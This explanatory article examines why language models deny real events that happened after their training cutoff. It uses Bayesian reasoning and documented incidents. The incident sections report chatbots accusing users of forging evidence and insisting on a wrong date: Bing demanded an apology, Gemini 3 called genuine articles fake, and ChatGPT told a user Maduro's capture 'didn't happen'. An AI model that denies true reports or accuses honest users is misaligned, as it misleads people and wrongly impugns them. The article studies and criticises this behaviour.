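# Language models that disbelieve real events after their training cutoff

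## Training cutoffs and the four ways a model can get new facts wrong

A large language model is a computer program that produces text after learning from a very large collection of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The collection ends at some date, but people use the model for months or years afterwards, while governments change, companies launch products and well-known people die. When a user mentions such an event, the model sometimes answers that it did not happen.

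In an invented example, a user tells a chatbot that Spain won the 2026 football World Cup and asks who scored the winning goal. The chatbot has no access to the web, and its training text ends in January 2025. It replies that the 2026 World Cup has not taken place yet. When the user insists, it suggests that the user has read a prediction or a satirical article. Spain did win, and Ferran Torres scored the goal, but the chatbot's training text predates the tournament. Chatbots with web search can answer this question more easily. In a test for Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all named the right winner. A later section describes real denials that users and journalists have published.

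### Cutoff, release and use

A model's training cutoff is the date after which it has little or no training text. A post-cutoff event is one that happened after a model's cutoff, so the same event can be post-cutoff for one model but not for another.

During training, an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model becomes good at predicting the next piece of a text. The weights then stay fixed. A developer could in principle keep training the model on each week's news, but major updates are rare. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), a study of how far forward in time models' knowledge extends, gives two reasons. Further training can be impractical for a large model, and new text can damage what the model learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers therefore mostly leave newer facts for the next model.

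The next model takes time as well. Anthropic (2026), the company that develops Claude, describes the sequence for its recent models: pretraining on large and diverse datasets, then substantial further training to turn the result into a useful assistant, and safety tests before release. The world moves on during all of this. For three models from the summer of 2026 the delay came to between two and five months:

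- Claude Opus 5 has a cutoff of May 2026 and a release date of July 24, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*, the developer's specification page. The gap is about two months.
- GPT-6 Astra has a cutoff of April 30, 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model came out on September 3, by the date in LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* (2026), an independent catalogue, so the gap is about four months.
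- Gemini 3.7 Flash has a cutoff of March 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), and Google released it on August 13, about five months later. Google DeepMind adds a warning that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. For a question in one of those domains, the gap at release was 19 months.

The delay between cutoff and release can be longer. Google gives January 2025 as the cutoff for its Gemma 4 models, which it launched about 15 months later, in April 2026.

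The gap then widens for as long as the model stays in use. Anthropic promises to keep Claude Opus 5 available until at least July 24, 2027, when the model will be 14 months behind. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model that Anthropic still offers, has reliable knowledge up to May 2025 and will be retired no earlier than February 5, 2027, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6*. By that date it will be 21 months behind. In September 2026, 20 months after the cutoff of its Gemini 2.5 models, Google told developers that it would keep serving them to existing users "until further notice". Businesses have a good reason to stay with an old model, since a product built around one version may behave differently on the next. OpenAI lets developers lock in a fixed version for this reason.

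A later release date does not guarantee later knowledge either. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about ten weeks before Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5* gives the same cutoffs for both models.

Training text can also be thin in the months just before the cutoff, which a single date doesn't show. Anthropic therefore publishes two dates for each model. The training data cutoff is when the text ends, and the reliable knowledge cutoff is the date up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training data cutoff is July 2025, but the reliable knowledge cutoff is January 2025. The two dates are three months apart for Claude Opus 4.6 and the same for Claude Opus 5.

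Coverage of the last months before a cutoff is thin because people go on writing about an event long after it happens. A change of government produces a burst of news reports in its first week, then years of analyses, memoirs, encyclopedia entries and passing mentions in texts about something else. A collection that ends a month after the change contains only the first reports, alongside years of text about the previous government. Old material in the collection adds to the imbalance. Pęzik and colleagues cite earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, who traced a mismatch between models' stated and effective cutoffs to duplicate documents and outdated pages in web crawls. An event from the final months before the cutoff can therefore cause the same trouble as a post-cutoff event, even though the training text contains a few reports of it. A later section explains how researchers can estimate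 from outside where a model's knowledge thins out.

### What a model has to go on

A model's weights don't change after release, so the current date can reach it only as text in its input. Without that text, the model can only guess the date from its training data. That data contains relatively little about the final months before the cutoff, so the guess tends to fall before the cutoff.

Models are unreliable even about when their own training text ends. xAI declared a cutoff of November 2024 for its model Grok-4, and measurements by Pęzik and colleagues roughly agreed, but when the researchers asked Grok-4, it answered November 2023. Giving a model today's date helps only if the model accepts it, and sometimes a model answers that the date must be a mistake or part of a test. Here, date disbelief means a model's stated doubt that the present date is what someone has told or shown it.

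One invented example can illustrate the remaining terms. Suppose Anna Berg was a country's finance minister at a model's training cutoff and Jonas Vik replaced her four months later.

Parametric knowledge is what the model can answer from its weights, with no documents supplied. For example, it answers "Anna Berg" when asked who the finance minister is.

The context is the text the model receives when it is used, including instructions, the user's words, documents and search results. If the user pastes in a newspaper article about Vik's first day in office, that article is part of the context.

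The system prompt is the part of the context that a developer writes in advance and places before the user's first message. It might read: "You are an assistant for a law firm. Today is October 3, 2026."

Search is a tool that sends a query to a search engine and adds the results to the context. A query for "current finance minister" would bring back pages about Vik. Not every chatbot has the tool, because a developer chooses whether to attach it and an administrator can disable it, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. Even when search is available, it supplies the new fact only if the model makes a query, and a model that already has a confident answer may not make one.

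A reasoning trace is text that many models generate for their own use before they answer. Developers show it in full or in summary. In this case, the trace might read, "The article names Vik, but I remember Berg. The article is newer than my training data, so Vik may have replaced Berg."

A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between the model's parametric knowledge and its context, in this case Berg against Vik. The conflict doesn't show which is right, because the article could be wrong or a hoax, or the model could have learned the wrong name originally. A genuine update is a new fact that makes a formerly correct answer out of date, as in this example.

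### Staleness, denial, accusation and hypothetical treatment

The complaint that a chatbot "doesn't know the news" covers four different failures.

Staleness means giving the old answer without comment. A user asks for help with a letter to the finance minister, and the model begins it with "Dear Ms Berg". Nothing in the context contradicts this, because the user has not mentioned Vik. Tom's Guide found that Claude, even with search switched on, named the iPhone 17 series as the newest after Apple had already announced the iPhone 18 Pro.

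A stale answer can affect decisions about people's health. Pęzik and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 whether manufacturing workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The European Union had adopted that figure as its limit in February 2024, after the model's likely cutoff, which the researchers put at October 2023. The model gave guidance based on older American standards with higher, less protective thresholds, and didn't mention that its information might be out of date. Because nothing in such an answer warns the reader, staleness is the hardest of the four failures for a user to notice.

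Denial means stating that a reported event did not happen. For example, the user writes that Vik has replaced Berg and asks about his first budget. The model answers, "Jonas Vik is not the finance minister. Anna Berg holds that post." This time the new information was in the context, and the model contradicted it. A reply such as "I have no information about a change of minister" is not a denial, because it accurately states what the model can and cannot confirm, though it may not help the user much.

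In an accusation, the model also makes a claim about the evidence or the person who supplied it. The user pastes in the newspaper article, and the model answers, "This article is a forgery. Please do not spread false claims about Ms Berg." This treats an honest user as a liar, and it is harder to correct than simple denial because the model can call the next article a forgery too.

In hypothetical treatment, the model seems to cooperate but handles the report as fiction, a simulation or a thought experiment. It might write, "In this scenario, Minister Vik would probably begin by cutting the fuel tax." Every detail taken from the article may be right, so a test that only checks whether the answer contains the name "Vik" would mark it as correct, even though the answer presents a real event as hypothetical. The mistake matters when someone acts on the answer, such as an editor who receives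 a summary of real news labeled "fictional".

Staleness occurs when the new fact is missing from the context, so an obvious fix to try is adding it. Denial, accusation and hypothetical treatment occur after someone has added the fact. Search can therefore fix staleness, but the model may still dispute the search results.

### Accepting an invented event

A model can also make the opposite error and accept an invented event. In this version of the example, Berg is still the finance minister, but the user pastes in a false article saying that Vik has replaced her, and the model drafts a letter congratulating Minister Vik.

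If the false article is a careful imitation, the model faces the same situation in both versions of the story. Its weights favour Berg, the context names Vik, and the article is dated after the cutoff. The model cannot use memory to tell the true report from the false one, because its training text contains neither. It has to use other evidence, such as the article's source, its plausibility or a search for other reports. Making a model more willing to believe new reports in general will make it accept more true ones and more false ones.

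For that reason, researchers need to measure the two failures together. They often create the false passages for such a test by invented substitution, replacing the right answer in a text with a wrong one. The test gives two scores. True-passage accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly when the supplied passage is true. False-answer adoption is the share of questions on which it repeats the planted answer from a false passage.

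A useless model can get a perfect score on either measure alone. On questions about post-cutoff changes, a model that repeats whatever it reads scores 100% on true-passage accuracy, but a second test shows that its false-answer adoption is also 100%. A model that ignores every passage and answers from memory adopts no false answers, but it gets every genuine update wrong.

The same problem affects claims of improvement. Suppose retraining raises a model's true-passage accuracy from 70% to 95%. If its false-answer adoption stays at 10%, the model has become better at telling true reports from false ones, but if adoption rises to 60%, the model has mostly become more credulous.

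Scoring should also account for attribution. The reply "According to the article you pasted, Jonas Vik is now finance minister" is sensible whether the article is true or false, because it attributes the claim to the article without vouching for it. A scorer that checks only for Vik's name would count that reply as a success when the article is true and as a failure when it is false.

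## What a model should infer from a report it has no memory of

A model that reads "Jonas Vik has replaced Anna Berg as finance minister" has two pieces of evidence, the report and its own lack of any memory of the change. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, shows how much each should count.

### Bayes' rule and missing memory

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A claim with a probability of 20% is true in one case for every four in which it is false, so its odds are 1:4. When new evidence arrives, the rule is:

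odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose one house in five on a street has a dog. A visitor hears barking from 60% of the houses with a dog and from 5% of the others, where the sound might come from a television. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 5, or 12. Barking raises the odds of a dog from 1:4 to 12:4, a probability of 75%. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

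Having no memory of an event is evidence of the same kind. Suppose a user says that Vik replaced Berg as minister three years before the model's cutoff. If that were true, the training text would mention Minister Vik thousands of times, and the model would almost certainly remember him. If the chance of having no memory is 2% when the change happened and 100% when it didn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.02, and the model should divide its odds that the change happened by 50.

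Now suppose the change would have happened after the cutoff. The training text could not include it, so the model would have no memory of it whether or not it happened. Both chances are 100%, so the ratio is 1 and the missing memory is not evidence. The model's clear memory of Berg in office is not evidence either, because she was the minister at the cutoff and the model would have that memory even if Vik replaced her four months later.

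Measurements on real events are consistent with this. Lai and Huang (2026) asked six models about events after their cutoffs, without supplying documents, as part of *FutureBench*, a test of how models weigh documents against memory. The models answered between 1.3% and 10.0% of the questions correctly. They therefore lacked the right answer about a real post-cutoff event at least nine times in ten, so the likelihood ratio of a missing memory is between 0.9 and 1.

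The months just before the cutoff fall in between, because the training text contains some reports about them but not many. If the model would miss half of the real events from that period, a missing memory has a ratio of 0.5 and halves the odds that the report is true. This period can be long. Anthropic gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4, but when Pęzik and colleagues tested the model, it declined to answer 29% of questions about events before February 2023, 47% of questions about the next 22 months, and 95% of questions about later events. Many of the questions were about details such as the score of a tennis match, and a model would remember a new finance minister more easily. If an event is obscure, a missing memory is weak evidence that it didn't happen, whatever its date.

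*Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of how deeply models absorb planted false facts, sorts those facts partly by date. The false claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 contradicts the training text. The false claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 contradicts nothing in that text and is often plausible from the start. The model has no contrary memory of the second event, but a withdrawal was still unlikely in advance, and Bayes' rule starts from that low probability. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) therefore goes too far when it describes facts dated after the cutoff as ones where the model has "no prior to overcome".

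Some models treat a lack of memory as strong evidence of fabrication even when it is no evidence at all. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well models detect invented references in academic papers. GPT-5.1, whose training text ends in September 2024, wrongly called 41.1% of the real papers in the main test fabricated, nearly all of which dated from 2021 to 2023. In a second set, from 2024 and 2025, the figure was 75.9%, with 56.2% for the 2024 papers and 99.3% for the 2025 papers. The model therefore most often called real papers fabricated when its lack of memory was the weakest evidence. Changing only the wording of the prompt shifted such rates by 10 to 37 percentage points, so the increase is more informative than the exact rates.

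Other models did better. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 84% of the real papers whose authors it could not name. It may have retained traces of those papers that the test missed, but the result suggests that a model can fail to recall something without calling it fake.

The same reasoning applies to a search that finds nothing, which counts against an event only to the extent that a page about it should already be there. Kim and colleagues let some models look papers up in databases, and the models tended to call a reference fabricated as soon as one database had no match. Each database covers only part of the literature, and new papers can take weeks or months to appear. With lookups, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly called real references fabricated about 3.4 times as often as without them.

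### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Before it sees any report, the model estimates a 20% chance that Berg has left office since the cutoff. She has about 20 plausible successors, so if she has left, the chance that Vik replaced her is 5%. The probability that Vik has replaced Berg is therefore 20% of 5%, or 1%, which is odds of 1:99.

A user then tells the model that Vik is the new minister. Suppose that 2% of conversations about this ministry would include that statement if it were true, and 0.04% if it were false. The second figure is low because a false statement would come from a mistake, a joke or a lie, and most of those would be about something else. The likelihood ratio is 50, so the odds rise from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of about 34%.

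Next, the model searches and finds an article in a national newspaper whose reporter attended Vik's swearing-in. Suppose the chance of finding such an article is 90% if Vik is the minister and 1% if he isn't. Finding it multiplies the odds that he is the minister by 90, to 4,500:99, which is a probability of about 98%.

This second step is valid only if the two reports are independent, meaning that what the user said had no effect on whether the newspaper printed the story. Suppose the search instead finds a blog that copies everything from the social media account where the user read the news. The blog is as likely to carry the story if it is false as if it is true, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 34%. Ten more such blogs would not change it. A site that repeats rumours but drops some of the false ones is stronger evidence than the blog and weaker evidence than the newspaper.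 If it would carry the story 40% of the time when true and 20% when false, the ratio is 2 and the probability rises to 50%.

The date of the supposed change matters as well. The table keeps all the other numbers fixed and adds the effect of missing memory.

| When Vik would have replaced Berg | Chance of no memory if he did | Probability after the user's statement | Probability after the newspaper article as well |
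|---|---|---|---|
| Three years before the cutoff | 2% | 1% | 48% |
| In the last months before the cutoff | 50% | 20% | 96% |
| After the cutoff | 100% | 34% | 98% |

In the first row, the missing memory is exactly as strong as evidence against the event as the user's statement is as evidence for it. A model that reacts the same way to a post-cutoff event is using the first row when it should use the third.

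Two reports can establish an event that began with a probability of 1%, much as a newspaper can establish the result of a lottery. Before the draw, each combination of numbers has a chance of one in several million, yet readers believe the newspaper that prints the winning one. A misprint could have produced any of millions of other combinations, so it was very unlikely to produce this one. Specific details that make an event less likely in advance also make a false report less likely to match it.

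This does not hold for details that a hoaxer would choose. False reports of a celebrity's death are common because they attract attention. If the user's statement about Vik were a well-known joke that would appear in 0.5% of conversations when false, its likelihood ratio would be only 4, and the probability that it was true would be about 4% after hearing it.

The result depends on these probabilities, and no model has exact values for them. If the starting probability were 0.1% instead of 1%, the user's statement and the newspaper article together would raise it only to 82%. A third independent source would then be worth looking for.

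### The date a model should assume

The 20% chance that Berg has left depends on how much time has passed since the cutoff. If the system prompt gives the date, the model can work this out. Otherwise it has to estimate the date, and the cutoff itself is a bad estimate because nobody outside the company was using the model then. A better one is:

best guess of today's date = cutoff + usual delay before release + half the usual period of use

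The formula takes half the period of use because, if people use the model evenly over that time, a conversation is as likely to fall in the first half as in the second. If most use comes soon after release, the fraction should be smaller.

Claude Opus 5 was released about two months after its May 2026 training cutoff, and Anthropic promises to keep it available for at least a year. The model's best guess for the current date is therefore about eight months after the cutoff, or January 2027. Any date from July 2026 to July 2027 would be ordinary, so the model has no reason to doubt a system prompt with a date in that range.

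During training, a model can't look up its own release date, so it would have to estimate it from the delays between earlier models' cutoffs and releases. Pęzik and colleagues list release dates beside the developers' stated cutoffs. For the 22 models with a single stated cutoff, the delay runs from about one month to more than a year, with a median between seven and eight months. More recent delays are shorter, a trend that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also notes, along with the fact that a stated cutoff can be wrong by a few months. An estimate based on older models may therefore be a few months too late, which is a small error compared with assuming that no time has passed.

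Models tend to date their own cutoffs too early, so a model should start the formula from a later date than its own estimate. The error can be large. When Pęzik and colleagues asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for its cutoff, it gave a date almost three years before the one OpenAI states.

A recent group of models provides a rough check on the eight-month figure. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test based on new biomedical studies, covers eight models with stated cutoffs from September 2025 to June 2026. When the paper appeared in October 2026, those cutoffs were four to 13 months old, with an average of about eight.

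The estimated gap then gives the chance of a change. Suppose finance ministers serve for three years on average and are equally likely to leave in any month. The chance that a minister has left after *t* months is 1 − e^(−*t*/36). That is 20% after eight months, the figure in the worked example, and 43% after 20 months. If a model assumes that today is its cutoff date, *t* is zero and so is the chance that Berg has left. Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero. Such a model would reason consistently from the wrong date and reject every report of a change, however good the source.

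### Scheduled and unanticipated change

For many events, scheduled dates are a better guide than a constant rate of change. Suppose a country's constitution limits presidents to two terms, and the current president's second term ends in January 2026. A model with a 2025 cutoff that believes it is now October 2026 should be almost sure that this president has left office, even without a report.

The term limit gives very little information about who the successor will be. If two candidates are level in the polls at the cutoff, each has a chance of about 50%. If the parties have not yet chosen their candidates, there may be 20 serious names, each with only a few percent chance of winning before the model considers the report. A 2026 World Cup result was nearly certain by late July, but with 48 teams, the average team's chance of winning was about 2%. To narrow down the name, the model needs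 other information, such as a list of candidates. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a US Open semi-final between Aryna Sabalenka and Jessica Pegula, where a model with no knowledge of the match could still name the winner half the time.

A model can infer less about who holds office from an election date than from a term limit. The date makes it likely that a vote has taken place, but the incumbent may have won.

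Deaths in office are not scheduled, but a model can estimate their probability from how often they happen. If 6% of 80-year-old men die within a year, the probability that an 80-year-old president has died in the year since the cutoff is about 6% before any report. A user's statement with a likelihood ratio of 50 would raise it to 76%, compared with 34% in Vik's case. In countries where a vice-president takes over automatically, a death in office is unlikely in any given year, but the successor is almost certain if it happens. This is the reverse of the uncertainty after a term limit.

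Coups and captures aren't scheduled, and the model has no useful base rate for whether one will happen to a particular leader. The capture of Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro, covered in a later section, is an example. Any one such event is very unlikely, but many are possible. If 1,000 different upheavals each had a one in 200 chance of happening per year, about five would happen in an average year, and the chance of a year with none would be less than 1%. A model in use for a year should therefore expect some true news that looks absurd to it. An improbable headline is a good reason to look for an independent source, but its improbability doesn't show that it is false.

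These differences also determine what a model may state as fact. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked on the opposite problem, where a model has to answer as if it were an earlier date, without using later knowledge. They had a second model criticise the answers under a rule that separates planned events from completed ones. An answer may say that an event was scheduled, announced or expected if people could have known that at the time, but not that the event has taken place, or that someone has won or died, if that happened later.

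When a model is answering questions in the present, the rule must also account for the current date. From memory, a model with a January 2025 cutoff can say that the World Cup was due to take place in June and July 2026. If the system prompt is dated October 2026, the model can infer that the tournament has very probably taken place. This inference can be wrong, since organisers sometimes postpone events, as they did when they moved the 2020 Tokyo Olympics to 2021. The model can learn that Spain won only from a report. The chatbot in the earlier World Cup example had learned the schedule but treated its cutoff as the present, so it said that the tournament had not taken place yet.

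No published experiment appears to compare how readily models accept scheduled changes with how readily they accept unanticipated ones. Lai and Huang sort their questions by date. Pęzik and colleagues rejected many questions about scheduled events, such as the date of Rosh Hashanah in 2022, because a model could answer them without any news. One date they classed as unpredictable was that of Disney's announcement that Bob Iger would return as chief executive. A direct comparison would need true and false reports of both kinds of event, from equally good sources. If models follow Bayes' rule, they should accept weaker evidence that a president has left when the term was due to end, but need as much evidence as usual for the successor's name.

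### "I cannot confirm this" and "this did not happen"

One objection is that a cautious model should deny whatever it cannot confirm. Users do bring invented events to chatbots, sometimes deliberately, and a chatbot that endorses a false report of someone's death can cause harm. On this view, wrongly confirming an event is worse than wrongly denying one, because it spreads a false claim, whereas a wrong denial at worst frustrates the user.

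A denial is also a claim about the world. "Vik is not the finance minister" needs evidence just as much as "Vik is the finance minister" does, and the model's memory has no evidence for either claim when it concerns the period after the training cutoff. The model can truthfully say "I cannot confirm this", which is a claim about the evidence it has.

Suppose the model in the worked example states something as fact only when it is at least 95% probable. After the user's statement, there is a 34% chance that Vik has replaced Berg and a 66% chance that he hasn't. Neither reaches 95%, so the model should withhold judgement. After the independent newspaper article, the probability that Vik has replaced Berg is 98%, and the model can agree. If the user had placed the change three years before the cutoff and offered no other evidence, the probability against it would be 99%, and the model would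 be justified in denying it. A high standard for stating facts therefore rules out most denials of post-cutoff events as well as most hasty confirmations.

A model can sometimes use general knowledge to deny a claim about events after its cutoff, even with no memory of them. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a check in which a model judged false claims about recent events and gave its basis for each verdict. In the final set of 240 false claims, the model had named general knowledge as its basis for 122. A claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips would belong in this group. For 108 others, the model said it had no reliable basis. These labels are the model's own account and may be inaccurate, but they show how often a model can lack grounds for a verdict. "Uncertain" was the right answer for those 108 claims, even though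 all of them were false.

Wrong denials also become more common than right ones when most reports are true. Kim and colleagues work through this for references, assuming that 2% are fabricated. In their main test, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47.6% of the fabricated references and wrongly flagged only 5.0% of the real ones. At those rates, out of 1,000 references, it would flag about 10 of the 20 fabricated ones and 49 of the 980 real ones, so only about one flag in six would be correct. A chatbot whose users mostly bring it real news has the same problem if it calls articles forgeries, and it accuses an honest person each time it is wrong.

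An instruction can get models to withhold judgment on a report instead of denying it, but most do this badly. Kim and colleagues added a note to their prompt that reminded the model of its cutoff and told it to answer "uncertain" if the paper might be newer or if it could not recall the paper. The original prompt already allowed that answer, but GPT-5.1 had given it for only 2% of the recent references. With the note, GPT-5.1 answered "uncertain" for 94.4% of them and no longer called any of the real ones fabricated, but it also gave that answer for 52.7% of the older references, which its training text could have covered. Qwen3-235B answered "uncertain" to nearly everything, old or new. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed little and still called 47.0% of the real recent papers on which it gave a verdict fabricated.

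Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to following the theory. It answered "uncertain" for 48.9% of the recent references and 8.7% of the older ones, and its false-alarm rate on the remaining recent references fell from 18.6% to 9.7%. Withholding judgement avoids a false accusation, but it leaves the user to check about half of the recent references by hand, so a model that can search should do so before answering "uncertain".

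A model that accepts reports at 98% confidence will still repeat a hoax in about 2 of 100 such cases. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which examines when a model should change its answer in response to new information, argues that the change should be judged by the evidence available at the time, not by how things turned out. By that standard, the model was right to agree even in the two cases where the report was false, and denying a report without evidence is unjustified even when the denial is correct.

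By the same standard, a model should not agree too easily. A single passage with no named source deserves much less trust than the newspaper article in the example. Lai and Huang tested six models with passages of that kind. The models repeated between 72% and 94% of the false answers about post-cutoff events when the instructions allowed them to rely on their own knowledge.

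## Public incidents in which chatbots denied real news

The best-known public incidents involve the opposite error. Chatbots disputed true reports, and some of them also blamed the person who brought the news.

### Bing and the wrong year

In early February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot built into its Bing search engine. Within a week, a tester asked it what time *Avatar: The Way of Water* was playing in Blackpool. The film had been in cinemas for two months. The chatbot replied that the film was not showing yet because it was due out on December 16, 2022, and added, "Today is February 12, 2023, which is before December 16, 2022" (Pringle, 2023, *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say*).

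The chatbot then changed the date and kept its conclusion. It said it was "very confident" that the year was 2022. When the user mentioned a phone calendar that showed 2023, it suggested the phone was faulty or the user had changed the date by accident. Uproxx's *Bing’s New AI Chatbot Is Apparently Gaslighting Users* quotes the chatbot's explanation that it had access to the web, the news, the calendar and the time. The chatbot finished by telling the user to apologise, stop arguing or start a new conversation "with a better attitude".

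The date February 12, 2023 must have been somewhere in the chatbot's context, but the chatbot still failed to infer that December 2022 was over. This should have been an easy case, because the model had the schedule and only needed to compare two dates.

Microsoft told Pringle that it expected mistakes during the preview. *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's post about the first week, attributed the problems partly to conversations of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model. Microsoft then limited each conversation to six turns. The limit would have shortened the quarrel but would not have prevented the chatbot's first mistake, which came before the quarrel began.

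The evidence for the episode is a set of screenshots. PC Gamer's *Bing's AI meltdowns make Portal's cranky GLaDOS look well adjusted* identifies the Reddit user who posted the exchange as Curious_Evolver. Silicon Republic warned that such conversations were hard to confirm, although The Verge and several other users had reported similar replies.

### Gemini 3 and the evidence it called fake

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, had early access to Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) dates his session to November 17, the day before the model's release. Karpathy said the model kept denying that the year was 2025 and inventing reasons why he must be tricking it.

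Karpathy supplied articles and images from 2025, and the model called them all fake and accused him of making them with generative AI. It claimed that real Wikipedia entries were computer-generated, listing the "dead giveaways", and cited small details in the thumbnails of a Google image search as evidence that those were fake too. Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. After he turned it on, the model looked up the news and accepted that he had been right.

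The model had some reason to trust its own search more than the articles Karpathy gave it. He could have forged the articles, but he could not easily have controlled what a search engine returned, so the search results were closer to independent evidence. That would justify caution about the articles but not calling them forgeries, and the "dead giveaways" were features of genuine pages.

Karpathy suspected that he had been using an earlier version of the model with an out-of-date system prompt. If that prompt contained an old date, the model had conflicting information from its developer and a stranger, which makes its disbelief about the date easier to understand. The session is therefore weak evidence about the version Google released publicly, although that version's private reasoning also contained doubts about the date, as the next section describes.

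### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On the morning of January 3, 2026, President Donald Trump announced that American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, Brian Barrett, executive editor of WIRED, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and added that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), an article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, quotes the exchange and gives September 2024 as the training cutoff of the ChatGPT version Barrett used.

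ChatGPT also listed causes for the user's supposed confusion, including sensational headlines, misinformation on social media and mistaking sanctions or criminal charges for military action. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes the list in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. Barrett had written to Marcus that morning to ask why the chatbots had failed. According to Marcus, Claude and Google's chatbot had got the news right.

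Perplexity, a chatbot designed around web search, failed in much the same way as ChatGPT. It replied that no credible reporting supported the question's premise, that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", and that claims to the contrary probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". CJR calls this answer technically accurate because of the words "late 2025". That description is generous, since the reply also said, without giving a date, that no American invasion had resulted in Maduro's capture.

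A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The label applied to the question, not the news about Maduro. According to CJR, something about the wording or the circumstances led the system to use less computing power on the answer, which may then have relied on old data.

CJR says ChatGPT answered wrongly because it didn't search. Searching costs money and takes time, so an automated router selects which questions need it, and the router can wrongly skip a search when the model's memory isn't enough. When the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR concludes that the router caused the error. WIRED had called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models with a cutoff. CJR objects that if a company advertises live search,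 and the search doesn't run on a plain question about current events, the company has sold a defective product.

Some scepticism was reasonable that morning. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that the capture was real but that widely shared pictures of Maduro under guard were fake, some of them made with Google's own tools. A chatbot could correctly have told a user that the pictures were fake, but that was no reason to deny the capture, which the White House had confirmed.

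### Denials after the first day

On the same day that the Tow Center received a correct answer from ChatGPT, the Indian news outlet Republic World published a test of four chatbots, *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026). Gemini, Grok and Perplexity all confirmed the capture and cited sources. ChatGPT also cited news articles but presented their reports as speculation. When the reporter asked whether the capture was legal, ChatGPT replied that the event was fictitious and that Trump was not the sitting president. It retracted the error after the reporter corrected it.

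Republic World attributes these answers to the August 2025 cutoff of GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model. That cutoff cannot explain the statement about Trump, who had taken office seven months before it. The statement fits much better with the September 2024 cutoff of the version that WIRED used, so ChatGPT may have passed the question to an older model.

*Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the personal blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces a long conversation from April about Maduro and Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, in which ChatGPT still denied Maduro's fall. This is one user's record, but it suggests that whatever OpenAI changed in January did not prevent the denial everywhere.

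In tests on later breaking news, chatbots have mostly invented or accepted false information rather than denied real events. In March 2026, Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the Iran war* gave the three chatbots seven prompts, including one about the reported death of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to a summary by the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, Claude won every round, Gemini invented the most details, and ChatGPT usually had the outline right but sometimes filled gaps with unverified claims. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact also found chatbots accepting fake images of the war as real.

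### Marcus's explanation

Marcus told Barrett that "pure LLMs", meaning language models without added tools, are "inevitably stuck in the past" because their knowledge depends on when their developers trained them. He added that the models learn how words go together but have no stable model of the world that they can revise. In his view, denials of new events therefore come from the same cause as other invented answers. Companies add tools such as search, which vary in reliability, and employ many people to correct individual mistakes as they emerge.

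The first part is true of all four products. Claude and Gemini also run on models whose training text ended before January 2026, and they reported the capture correctly on the same morning. An old cutoff therefore cannot explain why only two of the products failed. The most likely difference is whether each product searched and used what it found. Marcus's remark about unreliable tools allows for this, but if so, the tools explain most of what happened that morning.

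An old cutoff also doesn't explain why ChatGPT denied the event instead of saying that it could not confirm the report.

In Karpathy's session, Gemini 3 corrected its answer about the year within one conversation, as soon as it had search results to read and with no change to its weights. This counts against the claim that models cannot revise their view of the world. Marcus is right in a narrower sense, because the correction is lost when the conversation ends.

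Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after Barrett and found that OpenAI had "apparently already patched" the problem. He may be right, but the router could also have triggered a search that time. The denial that Republic World published two days later suggests that any fix was incomplete.

### What a few incidents can establish

The episodes differ in what the chatbot had available and in how far it went beyond a simple denial.

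| Episode | Web search | Failure | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, February 2023 | Part of the product | Denial and date disbelief, then accusation | Microsoft limited the length of conversations |
| Gemini 3, November 2025 | Off, then on | Date disbelief and accusation | The model accepted the year after searching |
| ChatGPT, January 3, 2026 | Available, apparently not used | Denial, with the user's sources blamed | Correct in later tests by Marcus and the Tow Center |
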